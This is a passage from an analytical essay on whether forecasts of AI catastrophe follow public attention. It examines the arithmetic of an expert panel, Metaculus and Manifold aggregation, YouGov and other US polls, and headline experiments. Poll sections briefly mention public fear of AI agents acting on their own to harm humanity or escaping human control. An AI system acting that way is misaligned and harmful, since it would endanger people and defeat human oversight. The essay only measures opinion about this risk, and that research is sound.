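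A smaller complaint was that panelists had to choose the best fit among three descriptions, so "slow" also covered progress slower than the slow scenario and "rapid" covered anything faster than the rapid one. One of the report's authors accepted the point and promised to make this clear, but defended asking about other people's votes. A question about what the panel will say has a definite answer in 2030, so the institute can reward those who get it right. Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament had a similar purpose.

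By early December 2025, the institute had accepted the main criticism too and changed its report and announcement. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers correctly, but nobody can recover probabilities from predicted votes.

The weights also date from before the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact and before another year of fast progress. If the weights should now be only 10% for slow progress and 50% for rapid progress, the blended estimate for 2100 rises to between 6% and 9.2%.

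#### Medians do not combine this way

The formula works for one person's probabilities, but not always for a group's medians. Here is an invented example with three experts and only two scenarios.

| Expert | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 60% | 26% |
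| Median | 2% | 10% | 60% | 9.1% |

Blending the medians in the bottom row gives $0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.8\%$, but the true median of the overall estimates is 9.1%. The two differ because the middle answer in each column comes from a different person. With other numbers, blending could overstate the median. The institute has each panelist's answers about catastrophe in each scenario. If it also asked them for real probabilities of the scenarios, it could calculate each person's overall estimate and take the median of those.

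#### How high could the real figure be?

Correcting the faulty weights and the misuse of medians would probably not raise the 2026 figure to 12%. If an expert thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as anything slower, her overall estimate cannot be higher than her estimate for rapid progress. If every expert thinks this, the group's median overall estimate cannot be higher than its median for rapid progress, which is 10%. By the same reasoning it cannot be lower than 2%, so the two problems affect only where the figure falls between 2% and 10%. A few experts may think slower progress is more dangerous, for instance because it would let dangerous systems spread unnoticed, but the written arguments suggest that most do not.

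The 2026 panel would probably have given a lower figure than the 2022 group if the institute had asked it the older question. That doesn't show that anyone's estimate fell, because the groups were different. The 2022 figure came from 30 AI specialists who had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, from a pool that included many effective altruists. The 2026 panel is much larger and includes economists and policy researchers, many of them from leading institutions. In the first three surveys, panellists from different professions gave similar forecasts about AI progress, which suggests that adding economists did not by itself make the panel more sceptical. But the panel as a whole may differ from the 2022 volunteers, and people who agree about progress may still disagree about catastrophe.

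If the panel's overall median is really about 4%, a difference in recruitment would have to be large to explain the gap, but if it is 9%, a few different people among the 30 in 2022 might be enough. The comparison is better evidence against a large rise among experts than for a fall.

### The question nobody has repeated

The simplest remedy would be to ask the 2022 question again in the same words and without scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published such a repeat. Its summary of Wave 9 gives AI catastrophe estimates only for particular scenarios. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, its paper on the wave that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, deals with the benefits of AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he wanted to track forecasts of existential risk over time, much as economists have tracked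 inflation expectations since the 1960s, but for AI catastrophe that series still has only the 2022 estimate.

If the 2022 participants answered the repeat, comparing each person's two estimates would show whether people had changed their minds. If the current panel answered instead, the results would settle the arithmetic above, but the two groups would still differ.

Even a perfect repeat would not fully separate the three hypotheses. AI was getting much more public attention by mid-2026 than in October 2022, before the first peak. If the original experts now gave 5%, their estimates would have fallen while attention rose overall. That would be strong evidence against tracking and would fit a reassessment. If they still gave 12%, their estimates might have been stable, or they might have dipped in 2024 and recovered. A higher estimate would be the hardest to interpret, because attention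 and AI capabilities both grew over those years.

If the institute repeats Wave 9, the results would give a cleaner test of the second peak in attention, because the panel first answered before that peak and each scenario fixes the speed of progress. If the median for rapid progress had risen from 10% to 15% in the repeat, publicity would be one obvious possible cause, along with anything the experts had learned that summer about how AI systems behave.

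## Open forecasting platforms and prediction markets

People can enter or change a forecast of AI catastrophe on any day on two public websites, Metaculus and Manifold, whereas a recruited panel gives new estimates only when somebody organizes another round. Metaculus opened one set of questions in 2018 and 2019 and has kept it open since. Its estimate of near-extinction from AI roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, as attention rose. A differently calculated version of that estimate fell by about two thirds between October 2024 and October 2025. These changes seem to support the tracking hypothesis, but a handful of people can move the estimates a long way.

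### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus and enter probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest ($n=1$) to newest ($n=N$), and takes a median in which forecast $n$ has the weight

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

Metaculus combines forecasts into a Community Prediction that heavily favors newer ones. If 384 people have answered, the newest 25 forecasts carry about half the total weight, and the oldest 192 together carry about 0.2%. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that when $N$ people have answered, roughly $\sqrt{N}$ people, or about 20 in this example, must forecast or revise to change the prediction substantially.

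Old forecasts can still affect the result because the weights depend on the order of forecasts, not their dates. If nobody has added or updated a forecast for a year, the result is based entirely on forecasts at least a year old. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is about eight years for a question open from 2018 to 2100. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* says that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for confirming an old forecast without changing it.

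Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better track records. The earliest dated estimates of AI catastrophe use this figure, so they are not directly comparable with later ones.

### Multiplying three questions

The longest-running estimate comes from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. Three of its questions form a chain:

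- Will the human population fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100?
- If such a catastrophe happens, will AI be the main cause?
- If AI causes one, will the population fall by at least 95%?

Multiplying the answers gives the probability of near-extinction from AI. In October 2024 the Community Predictions were 30%, 37% and 68%:

$$0.30 \times 0.37 \times 0.68 \approx 7.5\%$$

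The first two alone give an 11.1% probability of a 10% catastrophe caused by AI. That is close to the 12% from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament and about five times the superforecasters' figure.

The product is not anybody's actual estimate. Different people answered each question, and the product of medians isn't generally the median of the products, for the reasons given in the previous section. Forecasters also disagreed widely on whether AI would be the cause, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75% in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018).

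### The estimates at different dates

In the version weighted by forecasters' track records, the probability of a 10% catastrophe caused by AI rose from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023, and the probability of near-extinction rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. The Metaculus figures that Hadshar compared with the tournament's results, 3.99% and 1.9%, fall between the 2022 and 2023 values, but she doesn't date them.

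The next table uses the Community Prediction. The last two columns are products of the others.

| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if one happens | At least 95% die, if AI is the cause | 10% catastrophe from AI | Near-extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 37% | 45% | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| October 2025 | 33% | 27% | 26% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
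| Mid-2026 | 35% (October 2025) | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

The mid-2026 row combines two figures from a list of AI questions on Metaculus with an older answer to Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). It is fairly close to the Metaculus figures in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), which put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. The paper took these figures from the website Possible Worlds Tree, which draws on the same questions, as its creator explained in *Interactively Visualizing X-Risk*.

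The two versions can't be joined into one series. At one point the Community Predictions implied a 12.2% chance of near-extinction, while the track-record-weighted version implied 3.7%. The difference in method alone could account for the rise from 3.39% in September 2023 to 7.5% in October 2024, so these figures don't establish that fear doubled as attention faded.

On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate when an AI catastrophe will happen if one happens this century. The median answer stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year up to early 2025, and was April 2036 in October 2025, according to Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). The median may have been steady only because few people were revising their answers. These estimates also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since the question assumes one.

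### Did the estimates follow attention?

The doubling between 2022 and 2023 fits the tracking hypothesis better than anything in the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers' estimates stayed level or fell over roughly the same period. A general rise in pessimism probably doesn't explain the doubling, because over those 15 months the estimate for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens fell from 2.21% to 1.52%, although the one for nuclear war rose from 1.87% to 2.86%. But forecasters had also seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave them new evidence about AI as well as more news coverage.

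Most of the later fall came from the question about whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people. The estimated chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10% of people fell by only about a fifth. If the answer to the 95% question had stayed at 68%, the estimate of near-extinction would therefore have fallen only from 7.5% to 6.1% by October 2025. Forecasters on the site in late 2025 still thought AI might well kill hundreds of millions of people, but they were much less inclined to think it would then kill nearly everyone.

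The answer on 95% deaths had dropped to 45% by around the start of 2025, when policy attention was at its low point, which fits the idea that estimates track attention. But the answer had not clearly rebounded by mid-2026, after attention had begun to recover, and that fits reassessment slightly better. The readings stop before attention peaked again in September, so they can't show how forecasters responded to that peak.

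### A changing crowd could explain the fall

Between October 2024 and October 2025, the number of people who had answered the question about 95% deaths grew from 226 to 299. Even if none of the original 226 had changed their answers, the weighting formula would have given the 73 newcomers about 90% of the weight, so the new answers alone could have lowered the median from 68% to 26%.

Such swings are more likely because the forecasts are widely spread, so a few extra on one side can move the median a long way. When 241 people had answered, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019).

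The question about AI as the cause shows this on a smaller scale. Its median fell from 36.9% in February 2025 to 30% in March, while Metaculus recorded only four more forecasters. Those four, out of 384, carry about 10% of the weight. If they all gave low answers, the new median would be the 44th percentile of the old answers, or roughly 32% if those answers were evenly spread between the lower quartile and the median. One or two revisions by earlier forecasters could explain the rest of the fall.

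Metaculus attracted many new people in early 2025. *The State of Metaculus* reports more than 3,000 forecasters in one contest, twice as many as the year before, and more than 17,000 registrations for another. Only a few of them seem to have answered the Ragnarök questions, but that would have been enough to shift the forecasts.

Medians on questions with fewer forecasters swing even more. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median of 70 forecasts was 1% in October 2024 and the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given much higher probabilities. The median was 7% at one point in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025, by which time 140 people had answered. The rise from 1% to 7% is not good evidence that alarm rose sevenfold.

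None of the changes in the Community Prediction is clearly larger than a change in who was forecasting could produce. The same may be true of the rise in 2022 and 2023, but we can't calculate this because Metaculus did not publish the details of how it weighted forecasters by track record. Metaculus could find out for both periods by comparing only the people who forecast at both dates.

### Manifold and bets that nobody can collect

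On Manifold, traders use play money to buy and sell shares in an outcome. A Yes share pays 100 units if the event happens, so a price of 14 units implies a 14% probability. Markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 stood at 12% to 13% around the start of 2025. In June 2026, a listing on Accrue showed one of them at 14%, with 814 traders. The price hardly moved while attention partly recovered, but this compares only two dates, neither near a peak in attention.

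The price of a Yes share in a market on human extinction is hard to interpret as a probability. A trader who buys Yes and turns out to be right will be dead and unable to collect the payout, so she gains nothing by holding the share until the market resolves, even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely. That should push the price toward zero.

The problem with buying No is the low return. At a Yes price of 14%, a No share costs 86 units and pays 100 at the end of the century, a return of about 16% over more than 73 years, or 0.2% a year. Even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can do better almost anywhere else, so nobody has much reason to correct a Yes price that is too high. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a Manifold user who creates such markets calls their prices uninformative and says they "trade more like opinion polls".

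Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a market on extinction by 2030 that returns everyone's stake in 2027. Until then, traders who buy Yes and see the price rise can sell at a profit and use the proceeds elsewhere. Around the start of 2025, its price was 13%, compared with 5% in an ordinary market on the same outcome. The gap may exist because his readers are more worried than other traders. But the design also rewards people for predicting the mood of future traders, so the price could rise with attention even if nobody thought the danger had grown.

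### Why forecasters might still try

Metaculus has a milder version of the same problem. Its users stake no money, but they earn scores, and those who predict survival can't lose points to rivals because no one would be alive to compete if they were wrong. Some users have joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability of extinction allowed. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning from Possible Worlds Tree that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason.

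The strategy makes little sense for a question about 2100. Most current forecasters will be dead by then regardless of AI, and Metaculus itself may not exist, so the expected reward for gaming the question is tiny and even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes its forecasters as motivated by rankings, medals and prizes, but above all by wanting to be right, learn and contribute to a public resource. People also explain their forecasts in public comments, where a silly answer can hurt their reputation a little.

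The same article reports that the Community Prediction did better on ordinary questions than 99.5% of participants in one large annual tournament in 2023, and 97.7% in 2024. This is a reason to take the site's methods seriously, but those questions had answers within about a year. Forecasters learn which of their habits work by getting regular feedback, which no one has had on forecasts of human extinction.

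As with the surveys, a steady bias would matter little for a trend. The weak incentives are a bigger problem because they give people little reason to come back and update their forecasts. These platforms' main advantage over surveys is that forecasts can change the day after an important event, whereas AI Impacts has published nothing newer than its 2023 round. But the question about 95% deaths gained only 25 forecasters between late October 2025 and mid-2026, or about three a month. Earlier forecasters may also have revised their answers, but the data are much less current than readers might assume from a page showing today's date.

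### Disagreements of more than tenfold

Critics complain that aggregate forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. In one comparison, a chain of Metaculus questions implied a 12.2% chance of near-extinction at the time, while the site's most popular extinction question stood at 0.3%, a fortyfold difference.

Part of the gap is justified, because a disaster that killed 95% of people would leave about 400 million alive. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters estimated that if the population fell below 400 million, humanity would have a 22% chance of dying out within 20 years. Multiplying the 12.2% by that figure gives a 2.7% chance of extinction, which is still nine times the 0.3%. Doing the same with the 2.3% from October 2025 gives about 0.5%, which is compatible with the 1% that forecasters were by then giving on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017).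 The site's forecasts had become more consistent with each other, though possibly by chance.

The forecasts were not fully consistent. The 1% estimate comes from about 1,800 forecasters and covers extinction from any cause. On lbiii's question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), 76 people gave a median of 2% for AI alone. Both estimates could be right only if a group of fewer than 5,000 people had a good chance of surviving.

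Manifold's 14% for AI wiping out humanity is incompatible with Metaculus' 1% for extinction from any cause, which includes AI. In an ordinary market, traders who trusted the lower figure would respond to a gap that large by betting against the higher one, pushing the price down. On Manifold, they would earn about 0.2% a year in play money, so the gap can last indefinitely.

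## Public polls

Pollsters have asked Americans since the spring of 2023 whether they worry that AI could wipe out humanity. If estimates of catastrophe follow attention, the public's answers should have changed more than those of experts and forecasters.

Many polls cover AI, but Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most are snapshots and that comparable data is rare. The most useful exception here is a question about extinction that the polling company YouGov has repeated. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and had recovered almost completely by April 2026. These results match the fall and return of attention more closely than any other evidence on catastrophe. But some groups of Americans moved in opposite directions, which the national totals don't show.

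### Concern fell, then recovered

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov (2023) first asked this on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing industry publisher, reported the lowest result, 36%, from late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports 45%.

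| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Attention to AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Rising toward its first peak |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Just after the Bletchley summit |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Low, two months after the veto of SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | Low, a month after the Paris summit |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Starting to recover |
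| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Partly recovered |

This roughly fits the tracking hypothesis. The stability hypothesis can't explain a ten-point fall. Under the reassessment hypothesis, concern should have stayed low unless new evidence alarmed people again, which is possible given how much AI improved.

The timing of the recovery fits less well with the idea that concern tracks attention. Concern had returned to its November 2023 level by June 2025, when attention had barely begun to recover. Five months before Coxon's post, it was within a point of its April 2023 level. The September surge therefore can't have caused the recovery, though it may have added to it.

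In September 2026, YouGov published another comparison, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, in which 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If moderates were in between, the national total was plausibly around 50%, which would be the highest in the series. Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) dates Coxon's resignation to Tuesday 8 September. It is unclear whether YouGov did its interviews before or after he resigned, so the result is not yet evidence about the effect of his post.

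### Could the fall be an accident of sampling?

The formula for comparing two polls gives this margin of error for the fall from 46% to 36%:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{20{,}810}+\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1{,}110}} \approx 0.029$$

The margin of error for the fall is 2.9 points before weighting, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller poll. For its 2026 poll of 1,099 people, YouGov gives a margin of 3.8 points with weighting included, compared with 3.0 from the simple formula, which leaves it out. If weighting has a similar effect on the other polls, the margin for the fall is about 3.7 points. The fall was more than two and a half times that size. The rise from 36% to 45% is also well outside its margin of about 5 points.

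The smaller changes are less certain. The drop from 46% to 43% during 2023 is about as large as its margin of error. So is the six-point rise between March and June 2025, if the March poll had about as many respondents as the others.

All these margins of error assume random samples, but YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys. It used similar methods throughout, so any resulting bias should affect the measured level of concern more than the trend.

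The order of the questions may also have affected the results. In the first poll, the extinction question followed a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, the latter of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After readers and journalists criticized this, YouGov ran a second poll on 7 to 11 April 2023. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the extinction question. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of human extinction, and asked about concern only if people had not called extinction from AI impossible. The total was again 46%.

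The first poll covered all adults, whereas the retest and the polls from June 2025 and April 2026 covered only adult citizens. This change in the sample made no visible difference to the retest's results.

The retest provides less reassurance about the latest result. In the 2026 poll, the extinction question came last of the 30 questions on AI that YouGov published, after others about deepfakes, harmful weapons and conscious machines. People who have just answered such questions may be more likely to say they are concerned. However, the poll from late 2024 also asked about AI's effects on jobs and society and got the lowest total of all, so a questionnaire that covers worrying subjects doesn't always produce a high level of concern.

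The rise in "not sure" answers, from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026, makes little difference to the comparison either. Among people who had an opinion, 53% were concerned in the first poll and 54% in the second.

### Polls about AI in general

The fall in concern about extinction might have been part of a wider change in how Americans felt about AI. People who have come to like chatbots may be less inclined to express concern about any danger from them, including extinction. Several pollsters track these broader attitudes. None of the questions below mentions catastrophe, so they don't measure views on extinction, but they help explain the YouGov series.

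Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. YouGov asks what effect AI will have on society. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's results for March 2026 and the change since April 2025, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results for September.

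| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Negative effect on society (YouGov; 2026 from YouGov) | – | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

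Gallup's figures fell and recovered much as concern about extinction did, so general goodwill toward AI quite likely explains some of the dip in that concern. The public mood also seems to have shifted before concern about extinction did. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to harm society rose six points between December 2024 and March 2025, while concern about extinction rose one point.

Pew's results don't fit this account. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited never moved by more than two points after the summer of 2023. Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and a nine-point fall like Gallup's would easily have shown up in surveys of that size. Gallup asks for a judgment about harm and Pew asks about feelings, but that difference doesn't obviously explain why Gallup's series fell and Pew's hardly moved.

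The big change in Pew's series came earlier, between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% to 52%. That period included most of ChatGPT's first year, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The jump did not reverse when attention declined. Perhaps publicity can make people uneasy about a technology, and they stay uneasy after the coverage fades. YouGov's series on fear of extinction starts in April 2023, so it is unknown whether that fear also jumped early that year.

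### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change among them would be about 10 points after accounting for weighting, so the rise is too large to be sampling error. The fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from no change.

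Most of this gap may have appeared after April 2026. In YouGov's poll that month, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about AI ending humanity, and the difference between the two parties was well within the margin of error. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were about as concerned as those who voted for Trump. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies how people reason, reported around the same time that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. But in a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, after Coxon's resignation, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

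None of these comparisons is exact, because liberals aren't the same people as Democrats and "the risks of AI" could mean anything from unemployment to extinction. There were also signs of a split before April. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and early March, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

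Party loyalty may explain the gap between liberals and conservatives better than new evidence about AI does, because both groups could see the same products and accidents. Trump scrapped Biden's safety rules and promoted the industry, and voters often adjust their opinions of a technology to match their party's. If liberals saw AI companies as allies of an administration they disliked, they might have become more willing to believe the worst about the companies' products. But party loyalty doesn't explain why the two parties' views were still so close in April 2026, more than a year into Trump's term.

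The split complicates the tracking hypothesis, in which attention affects everyone alike. Conservatives also lived through the pause letter, the quiet period and the return of the subject, yet they were no more worried at the end than at the beginning. The comparison has only two dates, so their concern may have dipped in 2024 and then recovered. If so, it only returned to its old level, while liberals' concern rose well above where it had started. Who delivers the warnings probably matters as well as how many there are. Bernie Sanders, for example, probably persuaded more liberals than conservatives. Kuran and Sunstein's cascades could also happen separately within each group, because people mostly care about the approval of their own side.

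If party loyalty explains much of the recent rise in worry, the rise is poor evidence that Americans have examined the danger and found it larger. It isn't evidence against the danger either, because liberals could have become worried for partisan reasons and still be right.

Party differences may not last. In August 2025, respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and slightly more Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) chose robots or AI. Even this gap is misleading, because far more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (12%) used a choice on climate change, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI, whatever they thought of it.

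### The age gap disappeared

Between April 2023 and April 2026, concern about AI ending humanity fell among young adults and rose among older ones, so the national total barely changed, from 46% to 45%. In YouGov's retest of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%.

The age groups are small, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If each group had about 200 people in 2023, the margin of error for each change is around 12 points after accounting for weighting. The 17-point fall among the young and the 14-point rise among the old are both larger than that, though not by much.

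Young adults became more negative about AI in those years. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also describes rising concern among young adults, including growing worry about jobs. Young adults therefore seem to have become less worried about extinction while becoming more hostile to AI, perhaps because a hard job market felt more pressing than a distant disaster. This means general dislike of AI can't fully explain fear of extinction.

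Gallup's 2025 dip did not occur among adults under 30 either. In that group, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose between 2023 and 2025. If they make up about a fifth of the adult population, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 42% to 30%. Older Americans may have become less worried as AI became familiar, or as alarming stories became rarer. But both groups lived through the same decline in attention to extinction, so it plainly didn't affect everyone the same way.

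### Polls after Coxon's resignation

Several polls with alarming headlines appeared during the second peak in attention. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The two articles may well describe the same poll. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people believed AI could destroy humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

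The highest figure, 73%, came from a Quinnipiac poll on 30 September, in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This looks like a large rise from YouGov's 45% in April.

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Threatening human survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race, and "could potentially" weakens it further. Also, only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, whereas 18% of YouGov's were unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's April figure to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap.

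A softly worded question had produced a similar result in 2023, when 76% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, believed that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so the difference between 76% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 isn't evidence that fear fell slightly. Quinnipiac's figure alone also isn't evidence that fear had reached a new high.

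Quinnipiac's poll is more useful because it asked the same question before and after the surge. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% at the end of September. Any effect of Coxon's post on fear of extinction doesn't seem to have spread to opinions about AI in daily life. The share had risen earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while attention to extinction was still recovering.

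When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the kind of disaster Coxon described. Someone in the first group could be very concerned about human survival and still doubt that AI would ever escape human control.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry after that week's warnings, but "impact" covers jobs and schools as well as survival. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons a more precise question, whether AI ending all human life is a realistic or an unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Asking it again in the same words after news coverage declines would be a good test of whether the September alarm lasted.

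### How much thought is behind the answers?

A sceptic could say that people tell pollsters they fear extinction without really believing in it. The best evidence for this is a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

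That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and also ranked AI as a top issue. They are roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI as a top issue. The difference is smaller than one would expect from a belief that AI will probably kill everyone.

Voters may agree with the statement about extinction and still rank AI low because the statement, as Jain gives it, has no deadline, and voters tend to pick issues that affect them now or that a politician might fix. Many people who think a nuclear war could end civilization, for example, vote on grocery prices. Even so, a deeply held belief should have moved AI up at least some people's lists, and it barely did. The poll was taken before September, so AI may have ranked higher afterwards.

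YouGov's retest from April 2023 contains more signs of casual answering. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. When asked about humanity ending from any cause, 43% were concerned, but later in the same survey 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov suggests that naming a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern. If so, some of the concern reported in any poll that mentions AI and extinction together is a result of the question's wording.

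People also worry less about AI than about several other dangers. In the retest, AI ranked fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). When YouGov let people choose up to three causes in August 2025, 16% chose robots or AI and 55% chose nuclear war. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, so many of them were evidently more worried about other causes.

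People with more experience of AI were more concerned about it. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This gap doesn't simply reflect general anxiety, because the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% nationally. Respondents rated their own knowledge, but these results don't suggest that fear comes mostly from ignorance.

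If many answers are shallow, the YouGov series measures mood better than belief. People with no settled view are likely to repeat what they have heard lately, so their answers should follow the news more closely than considered estimates would. This would explain why public concern fell by ten points and then recovered, while machine learning researchers' median answer stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023. The fall in 2024 would then be weak evidence that people had thought about the danger and decided it was smaller.

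The word "concerned" also covers both how likely people think an outcome is and how much they dread it. In the retest, which asked about both likelihood and concern, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one, presumably because some of those who thought it likely did not fear it. For AI the two shares were almost the same, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned, so asking about concern rather than likelihood hardly affected the total in 2023.

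That 44% and the 27% of voters who called extinction from AI likely in June 2026 come from different polls with different samples and questions, so the gap between them is not good evidence of a large fall in the public's estimate. YouGov does not appear to have published a repeat of its 2023 likelihood question. A repeat would show whether concern has recovered since 2024 because people now think extinction is more likely, or because they find the idea more upsetting without thinking it more likely.

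## Experiments on exposure, persuasion and wording

In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell and recovered roughly as attention did, but too much else changed between 2023 and 2026 for the polls to show that news coverage was the cause. Experiments can test this more directly. If researchers show alarming headlines to a random half of a group and nothing to the other half, any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the headlines. Experiments can also show how much an estimate depends on how people are asked for it, which can affect catastrophe estimates far more than the headlines do.

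### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the texts differed in content but little in style.

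In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, with 4,800 Americans, they raised the ratings by 0.25 points. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

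To compare these shifts with a poll, it helps to turn them into percentages of people. The average rating on a five-point scale is

$$\text{mean} = 1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5$$

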